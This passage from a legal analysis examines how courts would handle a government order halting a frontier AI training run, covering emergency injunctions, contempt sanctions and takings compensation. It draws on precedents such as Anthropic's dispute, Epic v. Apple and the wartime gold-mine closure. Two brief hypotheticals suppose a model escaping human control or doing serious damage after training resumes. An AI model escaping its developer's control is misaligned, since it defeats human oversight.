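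A government that needed a judge to stop a developer would use much the same procedures. The side asking for emergency relief has to justify it, which would be the developer if a halt takes effect by itself and the government if it takes effect only once a court orders it.

### Restraining orders, injunctions and stays

A temporary restraining order is the fastest form of relief. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue one without hearing the other side if sworn facts clearly show that irreparable harm would happen before a hearing (reproduced in Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2026, *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*). An order issued this way lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for the same period.

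A court can issue a preliminary injunction only after the other side gets notice, and the injunction normally lasts until the judge decides the case. A stay suspends an order rather than telling someone what to do, so a developer could ask a court to stay the halt order. If the developer won an injunction instead, the government could ask an appeals court to stay the injunction.

Judge Lin put Anthropic's injunction on hold for seven days, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026). The government filed its notice of appeal on the day the hold ended, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic therefore got its ruling 17 days after it filed its complaint on March 9, but could not enforce the injunction until day 24.

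A party that wins an injunction normally has to post security to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Lin set Anthropic's security at $100. The federal government doesn't have to post any, so a developer wrongly halted by an injunction the government obtained would have no security to claim against.

### The four-part test

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), anyone who wants a preliminary injunction from a federal court must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that an injunction is in the public interest. The test for a stay is nearly the same.

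In that case, conservation groups had persuaded lower courts to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in exercises off southern California, because it might injure whales and dolphins. The Supreme Court lifted the two restrictions the Navy had challenged. It held that a possibility of irreparable harm was not enough to justify the restrictions, but it relied mainly on the Navy's need for realistic training and did not decide whether the groups were likely to win.

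A developer could have the better legal argument and still lose its emergency motion. In April, the D.C. Circuit called the questions in Anthropic's case "novel and difficult", postponed deciding them and refused a stay after weighing the harms on each side.

Irreparable harm would probably be the easiest part for a developer to prove. Lost money usually doesn't count, because a court can award it later, but the D.C. Circuit accepted that some of Anthropic's losses were irreparable because the company had no way to recover them. The government might answer that a halted developer could later claim compensation for a taking. A developer's public statements could also weaken its claim of harm. The judges quoted Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of Anthropic's customers would be unaffected, and used it to question how much the company was losing. A court could do the same with an executive's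 statement to investors that a pause was manageable.

When the government is a party, judges treat harm to the government and the public interest as one question. A developer would argue that its chips were sitting idle and that it was falling behind rivals. If those rivals were Chinese, it might also argue that the delay would hurt the public. The government would cite the danger that led to the order. A judge who took that danger seriously would be reluctant to let the training run continue, because a large company can survive a month's delay.

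### Arguments that the order is unlawful

The developer's best argument would usually be that no statute authorises the order. Existing export and emergency laws are hard to apply to a domestic training run, and since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, federal judges have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading.

This argument would be much weaker against an order under the FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it. The developer might also be unable to make it for the first 45 days, when courts could hear only constitutional challenges. In August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim, partly because a president who exceeds the authority granted by a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. By the same reasoning, a developer that said its half-trained model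 was not yet a "frontier model" would probably have to wait until the 45 days were over to make that argument in court.

The developer could also argue that the order was arbitrary, meaning that officials had ignored important evidence or given no sensible reason. Lin concluded that the Pentagon had acted arbitrarily against Anthropic, having prepared its factual case one business day after Hegseth announced the result. But the export control statute rules out the usual form of this challenge, and officials can sometimes issue a new order with a better explanation, as they did with the drillers.

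Due process normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes something from it, but officials can act first in a real emergency. Lin's example was freezing a suspected terrorist group's assets before it could move them. A dangerous training run that might finish within days looks like that kind of emergency, so a developer would do better to complain about what officials did afterwards. Lin held that when there is no particular urgency, officials must disclose their unclassified evidence and let an organisation reply before labelling it a security risk. A developer might persuade a judge to extend this to an unexplained halt order, like Lutnick's letter in June.

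### Whether training a model is protected speech

A free-speech claim would have two practical advantages. Laws that restrict judicial review generally leave constitutional claims open, and judges often treat a continuing violation of free speech as irreparable harm. The D.C. Circuit was less willing to find such harm in Anthropic's case, because the company had not shown that the Pentagon's action was deterring it from speaking.

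A developer challenging the order on free speech grounds could cite two earlier cases. In 1999, a federal appeals court held that source code was expression and ruled for Daniel Bernstein, who had challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption software. The court later withdrew that opinion. In 2024, the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in expression when they choose and arrange the posts in their users' feeds. A developer could argue that it makes similar editorial choices when it picks training data and decides how a model should answer. Its customers could add that they have a right to receive those answers.

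The government would reply that programmers read source code, but nobody reads billions of model weights to learn what the developer thinks. Courts that have treated code as speech have also let governments regulate what the code does. If officials stopped a training run because the model might become dangerously good at hacking, they would not be objecting to any message, so a judge would probably require only that the order serve an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. Courts also have not settled whether a model's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she was not yet prepared to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech.

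The free-speech claim looks weak against an order to stop training. It would be stronger against a ban on publishing a model's weights, and stronger still if officials objected to a model's opinions. Lin's free-speech ruling for Anthropic protected Amodei's public statements, not Claude's output.

### National security and secret evidence

In the sonar case, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that judges give "great deference" to officers' professional judgment about military needs. The Navy had earned some of that deference with sworn statements from senior officers explaining how each restriction would damage its training. The D.C. Circuit similarly refused to interfere with the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

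Lin accepted that she owed officials deference on security, but ruled against them because they could not identify a specific risk. To keep a halt order in place, a government would therefore need experts willing to swear to specific predictions about the model. Even then, a judge might defer less to a Commerce Department official assessing a commercial model than to an admiral discussing submarines, and less still to Florida's attorney general.

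Officials can also show a judge classified evidence that the developer's lawyers may not be allowed to see. The lawyers then can't correct mistakes, such as the Pentagon's belief that Anthropic could shut Claude down during a military operation. Secret evidence doesn't guarantee the government a win, since Judge Lamberth read some and still let construction of the Revolution Wind farm resume. The government doesn't always need it, either. In January 2025, the Supreme Court relied on the public record alone when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's sale or shutdown.

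### When the government has to ask

If a developer kept training, or if an order had no force until a judge backed it, the government would have to make the emergency request. Federal agencies have no general exemption from the four-part test. In 2024, the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board had to satisfy it to get an injunction against Starbucks.

The requirement that harm be "likely" could make it hard for the government to get an injunction. Suppose officials believe that a training run has a 5% chance of producing a model that escapes human control. That would be a strong reason to stop the run, but a judge might decide the harm is only possible and refuse the injunction. The government's best reply would be to define the harm as losing the chance to prevent the model from existing, which is almost certain if training continues. It could also quote the sonar decision,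 in which the Supreme Court thought it relevant that the Navy had held such exercises for 40 years and was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects", a description that fits frontier training much better than it fits the Navy's exercises.

An injunction must describe what it forbids in reasonable detail, so one that said only "stop training" would invite a dispute over whether it covered fine-tuning and small experiments. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65, the injunction would bind the developer and its employees, as well as outsiders who actively work with them after receiving notice. A cloud provider that knowingly kept supplying chips for the forbidden run could be violating the injunction too.

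A judge who saw an emergency could restrain a developer within a day. Florida waited almost four months after suing OpenAI before it asked for a temporary injunction, although its filing described the situation "in dire terms", according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). The time the case spent in federal court explains much of the delay, but OpenAI can still argue that a state facing a real emergency would have asked for a restraining order in June.

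### A 60-day halt, day by day

Suppose an official orders a developer to stop one training run for 60 days. The order takes effect at once, the developer obeys, and the law allows ordinary judicial review. Most of the timings in the table come from Anthropic's disputes.

| Day | What happens | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer saves the weights and stops the run | The order takes effect at once |
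| 5 | It sues and asks for a preliminary injunction | Anthropic sued five days after formal notice |
| 7 | The judge refuses a temporary restraining order | Assumed, because officials claim an emergency |
| 13 | The government responds | The D.C. Circuit's deadline was eight days after Anthropic's request |
| 18 | Officials lift the order, if talks succeed | The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days |
| 22 | The judge grants or refuses the injunction | Lin took 17 days |
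| 29 | Training resumes, if the developer won | Lin's seven-day hold |
| 33 | A slower court rules | The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to refuse a stay |
| 60 | The order expires | Its own terms |
| 205 | A court gives its final decision | The D.C. Circuit took 200 days, even on an expedited schedule |

The final decision would come almost five months after the order expired, so the emergency motion would be the developer's only realistic chance to keep the run on schedule. Judge Katsas touched on this problem in May, when he said AI "three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

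### When suing is worth more than negotiating

In this example, a developer that wins its injunction saves 31 of the 60 days, while one that negotiates a release saves 42. Let p be the chance of winning the injunction, q the chance of a negotiated release and T the length of the halt in days. On average, suing saves p × (T − 29) days and negotiating saves q × (T − 18) days.

If a halt lasted 45 days, the length of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with a 50% chance of reaching a deal would need about an 84% chance of winning in court to prefer suing. It would need about 68% for a 60-day halt and 54% for a 180-day halt. These figures are rough because each timing comes from a single dispute, but suing clearly becomes more attractive as the halt gets longer.

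Going to court also becomes more attractive when the developer has nothing like Anthropic's better filter to offer, because a quick deal would then be unlikely. The calculation leaves out the promises officials might demand in return for a release, which could last much longer than the halt.

A developer could challenge a halt order in court while negotiating with the government. The White House discussed Mythos with Anthropic in April while the company was suing the administration, so a lawsuit doesn't necessarily end talks. A lawsuit might even help the talks if officials feared a ruling that would limit their powers over every other developer.

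### If a judge suspends a justified order

Suppose the run had three weeks left when the order stopped it. After the injunction, training would resume on day 29 and finish on day 50. If an appeals court restored the order on day 51, the model would already exist, and staff might have copied the weights. A very capable model might also have done serious damage inside the company or escaped from it. A developer wrongly stopped for three weeks could resume from its saved weights, though it would have lost money and perhaps its lead.

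This is a good reason for judges to leave a plausible halt in place while they decide quickly. But officials could make the same argument for almost any order, and a judge who always accepted it would provide no check on them. A mistaken halt could even make the world less safe if it let a more careless rival overtake the developer.

Judges also have options between a full halt and none. In the sonar case, an appeals court told the trial judge to replace a complete ban with conditions under which the Navy could continue its exercises. A judge could likewise let a developer finish training but forbid it to use or release the model until government evaluators had tested it. That would not be enough if the model might become dangerous during training, but a judge who ruled against the halt could at least keep it in force for another week, as Lin did with the measures against Anthropic, so that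 an appeals court could consider the case before training restarted.

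## Contempt of court as a sanction against large companies

A developer that kept training after a judge ordered it to stop would be in contempt of court. The judge could fine the company every day until it stopped, jail the executives responsible or ask prosecutors to bring charges. But a fine would have to be very large, or grow very quickly, to matter to a frontier developer. The punishment might also come late. Apple violated an injunction for more than 15 months before a judge held it in contempt.

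Contempt punishes disobedience of a court, so ignoring an official's letter is not contempt, although it may be a crime under export law. To seek contempt sanctions, a government would usually have to sue and get a court order first. That takes time, but a judge can keep raising a fine until the company complies, whereas an agency can't exceed the maximum set by Congress.

### From a court order to a fine in 16 days

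A judge can hold a company in contempt only if the company knew about a clear court order and disobeyed it. The other side asks the judge to hold the company in contempt. The judge then holds a hearing, decides whether the company is in contempt and, if so, chooses a sanction. The company can then appeal.

A dispute can move from a lawsuit to defiance of a court order within days. In 1946, the federal government was running most of the country's soft-coal mines, which it had seized in a labour dispute. John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, announced that the union's contract with the government would end on November 20, which amounted to calling a strike. On November 18, the government sued, and Judge Goldsborough issued a restraining order without hearing from the union. Lewis ignored the order, and within days most of the mines were idle.

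The government asked for a contempt finding on November 21. At trial, the government called eight witnesses and the defence called none. Goldsborough found Lewis and the union guilty on December 3, and the next day he fined Lewis $10,000 and the union $3.5 million. They appealed at once and got a stay of the fines, but Lewis still sent the miners back to work on December 7.

In United States v. United Mine Workers (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fine against the union's president, John L. Lewis, but reduced the union's fine to $700,000. The union would owe another $2.8 million only if it failed to comply fully within five days.

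Goldsborough could act fast partly because a national coal strike was obvious to everyone. If a developer denied that its chips were training the forbidden model, a judge might need weeks of expert evidence to determine whether the denial was true.

### Civil and criminal contempt

The same conduct can be both civil and criminal contempt, as Lewis's was, but the procedures are very different.

| | Civil contempt | Criminal contempt |
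|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To force obedience or compensate the other side | To punish past disobedience |
| Proof | Clear and convincing evidence | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Jury | No | Yes, if the penalty is serious |
| Effect of obeying later | Ends a coercive sanction | None |
| If a higher court overturns the original order | The sanction falls too | A conviction can stand |

A judge who confuses civil with criminal contempt can have the whole fine overturned. In 1989, a Virginia judge ordered the United Mine Workers, then in a dispute with two coal companies, to stop blocking mine entrances and threatening employees. He later said he would fine the union $100,000 for each future violent breach and $20,000 for any other. After he had found more than 400 further violations, the fines came to over $64 million. The companies gave up their $12 million share in a settlement, but the judge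 insisted that the union still owed $52 million to the state and two counties.

In *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out $52 million in contempt fines against a union because the fines were criminal and the union had not had a jury trial. Each fine was a fixed amount for a past violation, so the union could not reduce it by obeying later. The judge had announced the amounts in advance, but that did not make the fines civil, since criminal statutes set penalties in advance too. The justices also gave weight to the complexity of the injunction, which they called an "entire code of conduct". They contrasted these fines with a daily fine for failing to carry out a court's command, which is civil because it stops growing once the defendant obeys.

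A judge who wanted to fine a developer quickly should therefore order something simple, such as shutting down a named training run and filing sworn confirmation by noon. A long injunction that listed forbidden kinds of fine-tuning and permitted experiments would leave fewer loopholes, but it would be more like the Virginia injunction. The court might need a jury trial before it could impose large fines for violations, and the developer could have finished the model by then.

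In a civil case, a developer could also argue that the order was unclear. The leading decision is Taggart v. Lorenzen (2019), which concerned creditors who pursued a man for legal fees after a bankruptcy court had cleared his debts. The Supreme Court held that civil contempt is inappropriate if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order barred the conduct. The test is mostly objective, so a developer's sincere but unreasonable belief that it was complying would not normally protect it. The decision also calls for "explicit notice" of what an order forbids, a point that Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) emphasizes.

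### Disobeying an order that turns out to be wrong

Lewis's lawyers argued that a 1932 law prevented Goldsborough from issuing the restraining order. The Supreme Court disagreed, but added that it would have upheld the criminal contempt convictions even if the lawyers had been right. The Court wrote in its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that parties must obey an order from a court with jurisdiction "until it is reversed by orderly and proper proceedings". This principle, called the collateral bar rule, applies even if the statute behind the order is unconstitutional.

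The rule does not protect a court whose claim to jurisdiction is frivolous, and later cases leave some room to disobey a transparently invalid order. A developer would be unwise to rely on either exception, because the law on how far governments can restrict AI training is unsettled, and a judge's view of it would rarely be frivolous.

A coercive fine for civil contempt is cancelled if a higher court finds that the injunction was wrong. A developer that defied an injunction and then won its appeal might therefore owe no civil fine, but it and its executives could still face criminal penalties for contempt.

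The rule protects court orders but not agency orders. A company prosecuted for ignoring an agency order can often argue that the agency had no power to issue it, unless Congress has barred that defence. The FRONTIER Act would bar it in a suit over a final order. Getting a court order first would therefore delay the government but strengthen its position.

### Whom a judge could punish

A court can't jail a company, but it can punish officers and employees who break an injunction. John L. Lewis, the leader of the miners' union, had to pay his $10,000 fine himself. Prosecutors did not ask for prison, and according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Heavily Fined*, their lawyer said a jail sentence could "accomplish nothing" at that time. Presumably they feared it would make the miners more determined. About 400,000 soft-coal miners belonged to the union, and an AI executive is unlikely to have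 that kind of following.

Jailing someone until they obey is the classic sanction for civil contempt, and it doesn't require a jury. If a chief executive had the power to stop a run and refused, a judge could jail them until the run stopped. This would be an extraordinary step against a large company, and the company would find it much harder to treat as a business expense than a fine.

Engineers who knew about the injunction and kept the run going could be in contempt too. Some might refuse to continue it even if their employer offered to pay any fine.

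### Apple and the App Store injunction

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over its App Store rules. Apple usually kept 30% of what users paid for digital goods inside apps and barred developers from directing users to other ways of paying. In September 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected most of Epic's claims but ordered Apple to stop prohibiting buttons, links and other "calls to action" that led customers elsewhere. An appeals court suspended the order while Apple appealed, so it took effect only on January 17, 2024, after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

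In its later opinion, reproduced in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026), the Ninth Circuit explains that Apple had considered two options. It could let developers use links without a fee but tightly restrict their design, or relax the design rules and charge 27% on purchases made through the links. Apple instead combined the fee with the tight design restrictions.

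Developers who linked to their own payment systems would spend more on handling payments than the 3% they saved by not using Apple's. Apple also required them to use one of five templates for the link, and did not allow a "button" to have a visible outline. Users who tapped a link saw a warning screen that Apple's staff had discussed making "scarier". Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that any developer had sent customers to its own payment system on those terms.

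In March 2024, Epic asked the judge to enforce the injunction against Apple. She held six days of hearings that May, began to suspect that Apple was hiding the real reasons for its response to the injunction, and ordered it to hand over its internal documents. Apple claimed legal privilege over many of them but later withdrew or lost most of those claims. After three more days of hearings, she held Apple in civil contempt on April 30, 2025, 469 days after the injunction took effect.

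In Epic Games v. Apple, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote, "This is an injunction, not a negotiation." She found that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had ignored Phillip Schiller, a senior colleague who wanted the company to comply, and that a finance vice president, Alex Roman, had lied under oath. She referred Apple and Roman, but not Cook, to federal prosecutors for a criminal contempt investigation, and took no position on whether they should bring charges. No charges appear to have been made public. Apple has maintained that it tried to comply and that she unfairly impugned its motives.

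Apple paid no fine for the contempt itself, because Epic had not asked for one. Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to cover the costs of the dispute over privileged documents. More importantly, she immediately banned Apple from charging any commission on purchases made outside an app.

In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding. It held that two of Apple's design rules broke the letter of the injunction, and that a company can also be in contempt for violating an injunction's spirit. The injunction did not mention commissions, but the judges thought a fee high enough to stop anyone using a link amounted to a prohibition. However, they reversed the permanent ban on commissions because Apple could not end it by obeying, which made it look like a criminal punishment. They suggested that Judge Gonzalez Rogers could forbid commissions until she had approved a reasonable one.

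The contempt case against Apple is still pending. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a judge can find contempt based on an injunction's "spirit" when its text does not address the conduct (U.S. Supreme Court, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). Epic Games (2026) argued that the case does not really raise this question. In August, the justices briefly paused the proceedings before Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who had refused to pause them herself (Law360, *Apple Gets Brief Pause In App Store Case From High Court*). By late November, 32 states, Spotify and Microsoft were backing the contempt ruling (Levytam, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, 2026).

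The outcome of Apple's case will affect halt orders, especially because Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's rule applies. If Apple wins, a developer could more safely restart a halted run as a nominally new model, unless the order clearly ruled that out. The Interior Department escaped contempt in a similar way, by issuing a second drilling ban. Judges would respond by writing longer orders, and fines for breaking those orders would be more likely to require a jury.

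Apple may well have profited from its disobedience. Gadget Hacks quotes Epic's claim that the contempt delayed competition by more than two years and earned Apple "billions of dollars". Epic is not a neutral source, but Apple was protecting a large source of income and has so far paid little for the violation beyond legal costs. A developer that gained 15 months in the same way could train and release a new model before a judge punished it.

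### What fine would outweigh a 60-day lead

Suppose a judge fines a developer $1 million for each day it keeps training. The Justice Department asked a court to fine Microsoft that amount in 1997, in a dispute over its web browser, though Microsoft never had to pay it. Over 60 days, the developer would owe $60 million. If the fine instead started at $1 million and doubled every day, the total after n days would be (2ⁿ − 1) million dollars.

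| Days of disobedience | Flat fine, total | Doubling fine, total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 million | $31 million |
| 10 | $10 million | $1.02 billion |
| 14 | $14 million | $16.4 billion |
| 20 | $20 million | $1.05 trillion |
| 60 | $60 million | More than any company could pay |

Nobody knows what a 60-day lead over rivals is worth, but it could easily be more than the $60 million that a flat fine of $1 million a day would total. If the lead were worth $1 billion, a flat fine would have to be about $17 million a day to cancel the gain. If it were worth 1% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, or $9.65 billion, the fine would have to be about $161 million a day. A fine that started at $1 million and doubled every day would total more than $1 billion by day 10 and more than $9.65 billion by day 14.

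The doubling fine also works better than a flat fine on a developer that doubts it will ever have to pay. If the developer sees only a 50% chance that the fine will survive an appeal, a flat fine has to be twice as large to have the same effect, while a doubling fine only has to run for about one more day.

A fine that starts at $1 million a day and doubles daily is a weak deterrent when a training run is nearly finished. A developer with five days left would owe just $31 million, which it might gladly pay to complete the model. Starting at $100 million would raise the five-day total to $3.1 billion. In either case, the fine starts only after the judge has found contempt. If that took 16 days, as it did with Lewis, a 60-day run would be more than a quarter done.

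A judge could also remove the incentive to disobey by forbidding the developer to use or release the model until it complied. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Apple's commissions, the judge would need to give the company a way to end the ban. For example, the developer could surrender the weights it had trained in violation of the order and resume from an earlier copy if the halt ended. Such a ban would probably deter a developer more than a moderate fine, because the developer would gain nothing from the extra training. The ban would not work if someone had secretly copied the weights.

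### Excessive fines, pardons and reluctant officials

A developer would certainly call a fine that doubled every day excessive. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, but it limits punishment, and the government would answer that a coercive fine is not punishment because the company could stop it at any time by obeying. The 1947 decision on the coal strike gives judges a more practical test, under which they should consider the harm that continued disobedience threatens, how well a fine is likely to work and how much the defendant can afford. These factors favour a much larger fine for a frontier developer than for a company like Lavabit, which gave in at $5,000 a day. But a judge would probably have to cap the total of a fine that doubled daily, because after 20 days it would exceed the value of nearly any company.

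The president can pardon criminal contempt of a federal court. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1925, and in 2017 President Trump pardoned Joe Arpaio, a former Arizona sheriff convicted of disobeying a judge's order. The 1925 decision distinguished criminal from civil contempt, so a pardon probably couldn't cancel a daily fine meant to force a company to obey. A president also can't pardon contempt of a state court, so if Florida won its injunction and OpenAI disobeyed it, the president couldn't pardon the company.

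A president who had asked for a halt would be unlikely to pardon a developer for ignoring it. The executive branch is more likely to undermine contempt sanctions when a state or a private party wins a federal injunction that the White House opposes. The US marshals, who make arrests for federal courts, belong to the executive branch and might not act. *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive* (Noll, 2025) argues that judges have other tools, such as appointing their own deputies and imposing sanctions that don't involve custody. The paper is about officials who defy courts, and a company should be easier to sanction because its banks would probably obey an order to hand over money. If federal prosecutors declined to bring a criminal contempt case, the judge could appoint another lawyer to do it.

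The government might also drop its request for sanctions in return for promises about the developer's next model, much as the Virginia coal companies gave up their share of the fines when they settled with the union. A developer that expected such a deal would have less reason to fear fines, even if they doubled every day.

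## Whether the government would owe compensation

A developer that expects the government to cover its losses can obey a halt order and sue for the money later. Under current law, the developer would probably get little or nothing. American courts usually award compensation when officials take over a business or its premises, but not when they only order it to stop work. In the closest precedent, the government closed gold mines across the country for more than two years during the Second World War and paid the owners nothing.

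The right to payment comes from the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". The Supreme Court said in 1960 that the clause is meant to stop the government from making a few people bear burdens that the public as a whole should bear.

### Seizing property and restricting its use

The government has to pay when officials physically take property, even if they had a good reason and soon gave it back. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the stock of major AI companies, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, called this an obvious case of confiscation. Physical takings can also be much smaller. In 2021, the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year.

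A halt order would normally be a regulation rather than a seizure, because the developer would keep its chips and weights and lose only the right to use them in a certain way. Courts judge most regulations by three factors from the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in Penn Central: the economic impact on the owner, the interference with reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. Multifamily Dive reported that Ethan Blevins of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative nonprofit, surveyed more than 200 state court cases and found that owners almost always lose.

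An owner doesn't need to rely on the three factors if it can prove that a regulation leaves the property with no economically beneficial use. A developer might argue this about a half-trained model, but it would have to distinguish its case from Tahoe-Sierra (2002). There the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking, partly because land recovers its value when a temporary ban ends. A half-trained model might not recover its value if rivals released better ones in the meantime, though the developer's chips would still be useful after the halt.

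### The closure of the gold mines

In 1942, mines producing copper and other metals for the war were short of skilled workers, and officials thought the gold mines could supply them. On October 8, the War Production Board issued Limitation Order L-208, which required operators of nonessential gold mines to start closing at once, stop new development within seven days, and end everything except maintenance within 60 days. Wilful violation was a crime, but the Board exempted small mines and let operators appeal by letter if they faced "exceptional and unreasonable hardship".

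Disappointingly few gold miners moved to the other mines, but the order lasted until June 30, 1945. The owners spent years asking Congress for help, but bills to compensate them failed in 1945 and 1949, and nobody sued until 1950. The Court of Claims dismissed the first suit, then allowed a similar one in 1952 because the mine owners who brought it had explained in detail why they thought the order was arbitrary. Congress responded by waiving the six-year time limit on suing for the other owners. The court eventually ruled that six companies deserved compensation, and the government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million.

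The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in United States v. Central Eureka Mining in June 1958, more than 15 years after the mines closed. Justice Harold Burton wrote in the opinion (reproduced on FindLaw) that the government had never occupied or used the mines, and that the owners' losses were incidental to a lawful regulation of scarce equipment and labour. He also noted that the ordinary remedy for an arbitrary order is an injunction. A developer that thinks its halt order is arbitrary should therefore seek an injunction immediately and not count on damages afterwards.

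Justice John Harlan dissented, pointing out that L-208 was the only wartime order that by its terms closed a lawful, productive industry at severe cost. The government wanted the mines idle so that the miners would leave, and the order achieved this. Harlan saw no practical difference between this and occupying the mines, and did not think payment should depend on whether officials had planted an American flag on the site. He was right about the economics, but the majority's rule still stands.

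An AI developer's claim would in one way be weaker than that of the gold mine owners, who lost even though their mines weren't dangerous to the public and the government closed the mines only to free resources for other work. A developer could answer that the Court was deferring to officials during a world war, and that judges should demand more of officials in peacetime.

### The coal mine the government paid for

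United States v. Pewee Coal (1951) concerned a coal mine that the government controlled from May 1 to October 12, 1943. The government had taken possession of most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike. It made mine officials agree to act as its agents, fly the American flag and put up placards reading "United States Property!"

All nine justices agreed that this was a taking but disagreed about compensation. Pewee had lost $36,128.96 over the period, and the Court of Claims had awarded it only $2,241.26, mostly for a pay rise that the War Labor Board had recommended. Four justices thought that a government running a business should bear its losses like any other owner. Four others would have paid Pewee nothing, because the company had not shown that the government had cost it anything. Justice Stanley Reed provided the fifth vote for the award, on the narrower ground that the government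 should pay for losses it had caused.

The opinion, also on FindLaw, gives the reasonable value of the property's use as the usual measure of compensation for temporary possession of a business, which is closer to rent than to lost profit. If officials took over a developer's data centre and ran it, as Truman's officials nominally did with the steel mills, the developer could claim rent for the chips but might get nothing for falling behind its rivals.

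### Claims over COVID-19 closures

Many businesses that closed during the pandemic sued for compensation, and those that complained only about having to close have mostly lost. In 640 Tenth v. Newsom, a state appeals court ruled against owners of Californian restaurants, gyms and other businesses. According to JD Supra's summary of how the court applied the three factors, the closures were unexpected, which helped the owners, but the court thought an economic loss should reach about 85% of a property's value to count as severe. The court also described the closures as temporary measures against serious public harm, and compared them to the gold mine order and to a flea market's five-month closure while live munitions were cleared from the site.

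A Michigan gym that had to close for six months lost on similar grounds. The appeals court reasoned that the closure was temporary, the property kept some value, and the state was trying to prevent the spread of a deadly virus (Network for Public Health Law, *The Gym 24/7 Fitness, LLC v. Michigan*, 2022). The Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear the case in August 2024, with two justices dissenting (WDET, *Michigan Supreme Court sides with state in COVID-19 shutdown cases*, 2024). The gym then asked the U.S. Supreme Court to clarify or overrule Penn Central, but the Court refused to hear the case in June 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *The Gym 24/7 Fitness, LLC v. Michigan*).

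Property owners have done better when they could describe an emergency measure as a physical taking. In April 2020, Walton County in Florida closed all its beaches, including private ones. Officers drove across private beaches several times an hour, parked on them and threatened owners with arrest. The Eleventh Circuit held in *Alford v. Walton County* (2025) that this was a physical taking and that "there is no COVID exception to the Takings Clause". The county asked the full court to rehear the case (Vasquez 2025, *Another look sought in COVID-19 beach fight*), and no later ruling appears to be public. Appeals courts disagree about emergencies more generally. *There is no COVID exception to the takings clause* (Berger 2025) contrasts the beach case with another recent appeal, Pena, in which the court relied on history instead of requiring payment in every case.

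Landlords have also made progress against the federal government over its ban on evicting many tenants who didn't pay rent between September 2020 and August 2021. In *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit held that they had a plausible claim for a physical taking, because the ban forced them to keep housing people they wanted to remove. By September 2026, more than 2,600 landlords had joined the case and were negotiating a settlement of about $1 billion, according to CRE Daily's *Landlord Eviction Moratorium Lawsuit Grows to 2,600*. They had originally sought $26 billion. But in August, a Seattle federal judge rejected similar claims over state and city eviction bans, according to Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed*.

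Whether the government has to pay could therefore depend on how officials enforce the halt. An order for a developer to switch off its own chips and stay out of the building resembles L-208, but if marshals lock the staff out for 90 days, the developer can cite the beach case. The government would reply that officials have always been allowed to enter private property to avert an imminent public disaster, an exception the Eleventh Circuit acknowledged. That exception fits an entry lasting a few hours better than a three-month lockout.

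An order to delete the weights would destroy property permanently, so the developer would have a stronger claim than after an order to pause. The government might cite the Supreme Court's 1952 Caltex decision, reproduced in Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*. American engineers had destroyed oil terminals that the enemy was about to capture, and the Court denied compensation, attributing the loss to "the fortunes of war". A judge would probably want evidence of a comparable emergency before applying Caltex to a commercial model.

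### Model weights as trade secrets

In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are private property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data to register its pesticides. The law promised secrecy for some of this data when Monsanto submitted it, and the Court held that the agency could not use that data to approve competitors' products without compensation. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) argues that AI companies are especially likely to bring takings claims because trade secret law is often the only legal protection for model weights.

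A halt order would leave the weights secret, so Monsanto wouldn't help a developer much in challenging one. The case would matter more if officials also required the developer to publish technical details or share its weights with a competitor. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), xAI made this kind of argument against California's disclosure law, claiming that the state was appropriating its trade secrets and destroying their value through regulation. The district court was not persuaded because xAI had not shown that the required disclosures threatened any secrets.

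### Where a developer would sue

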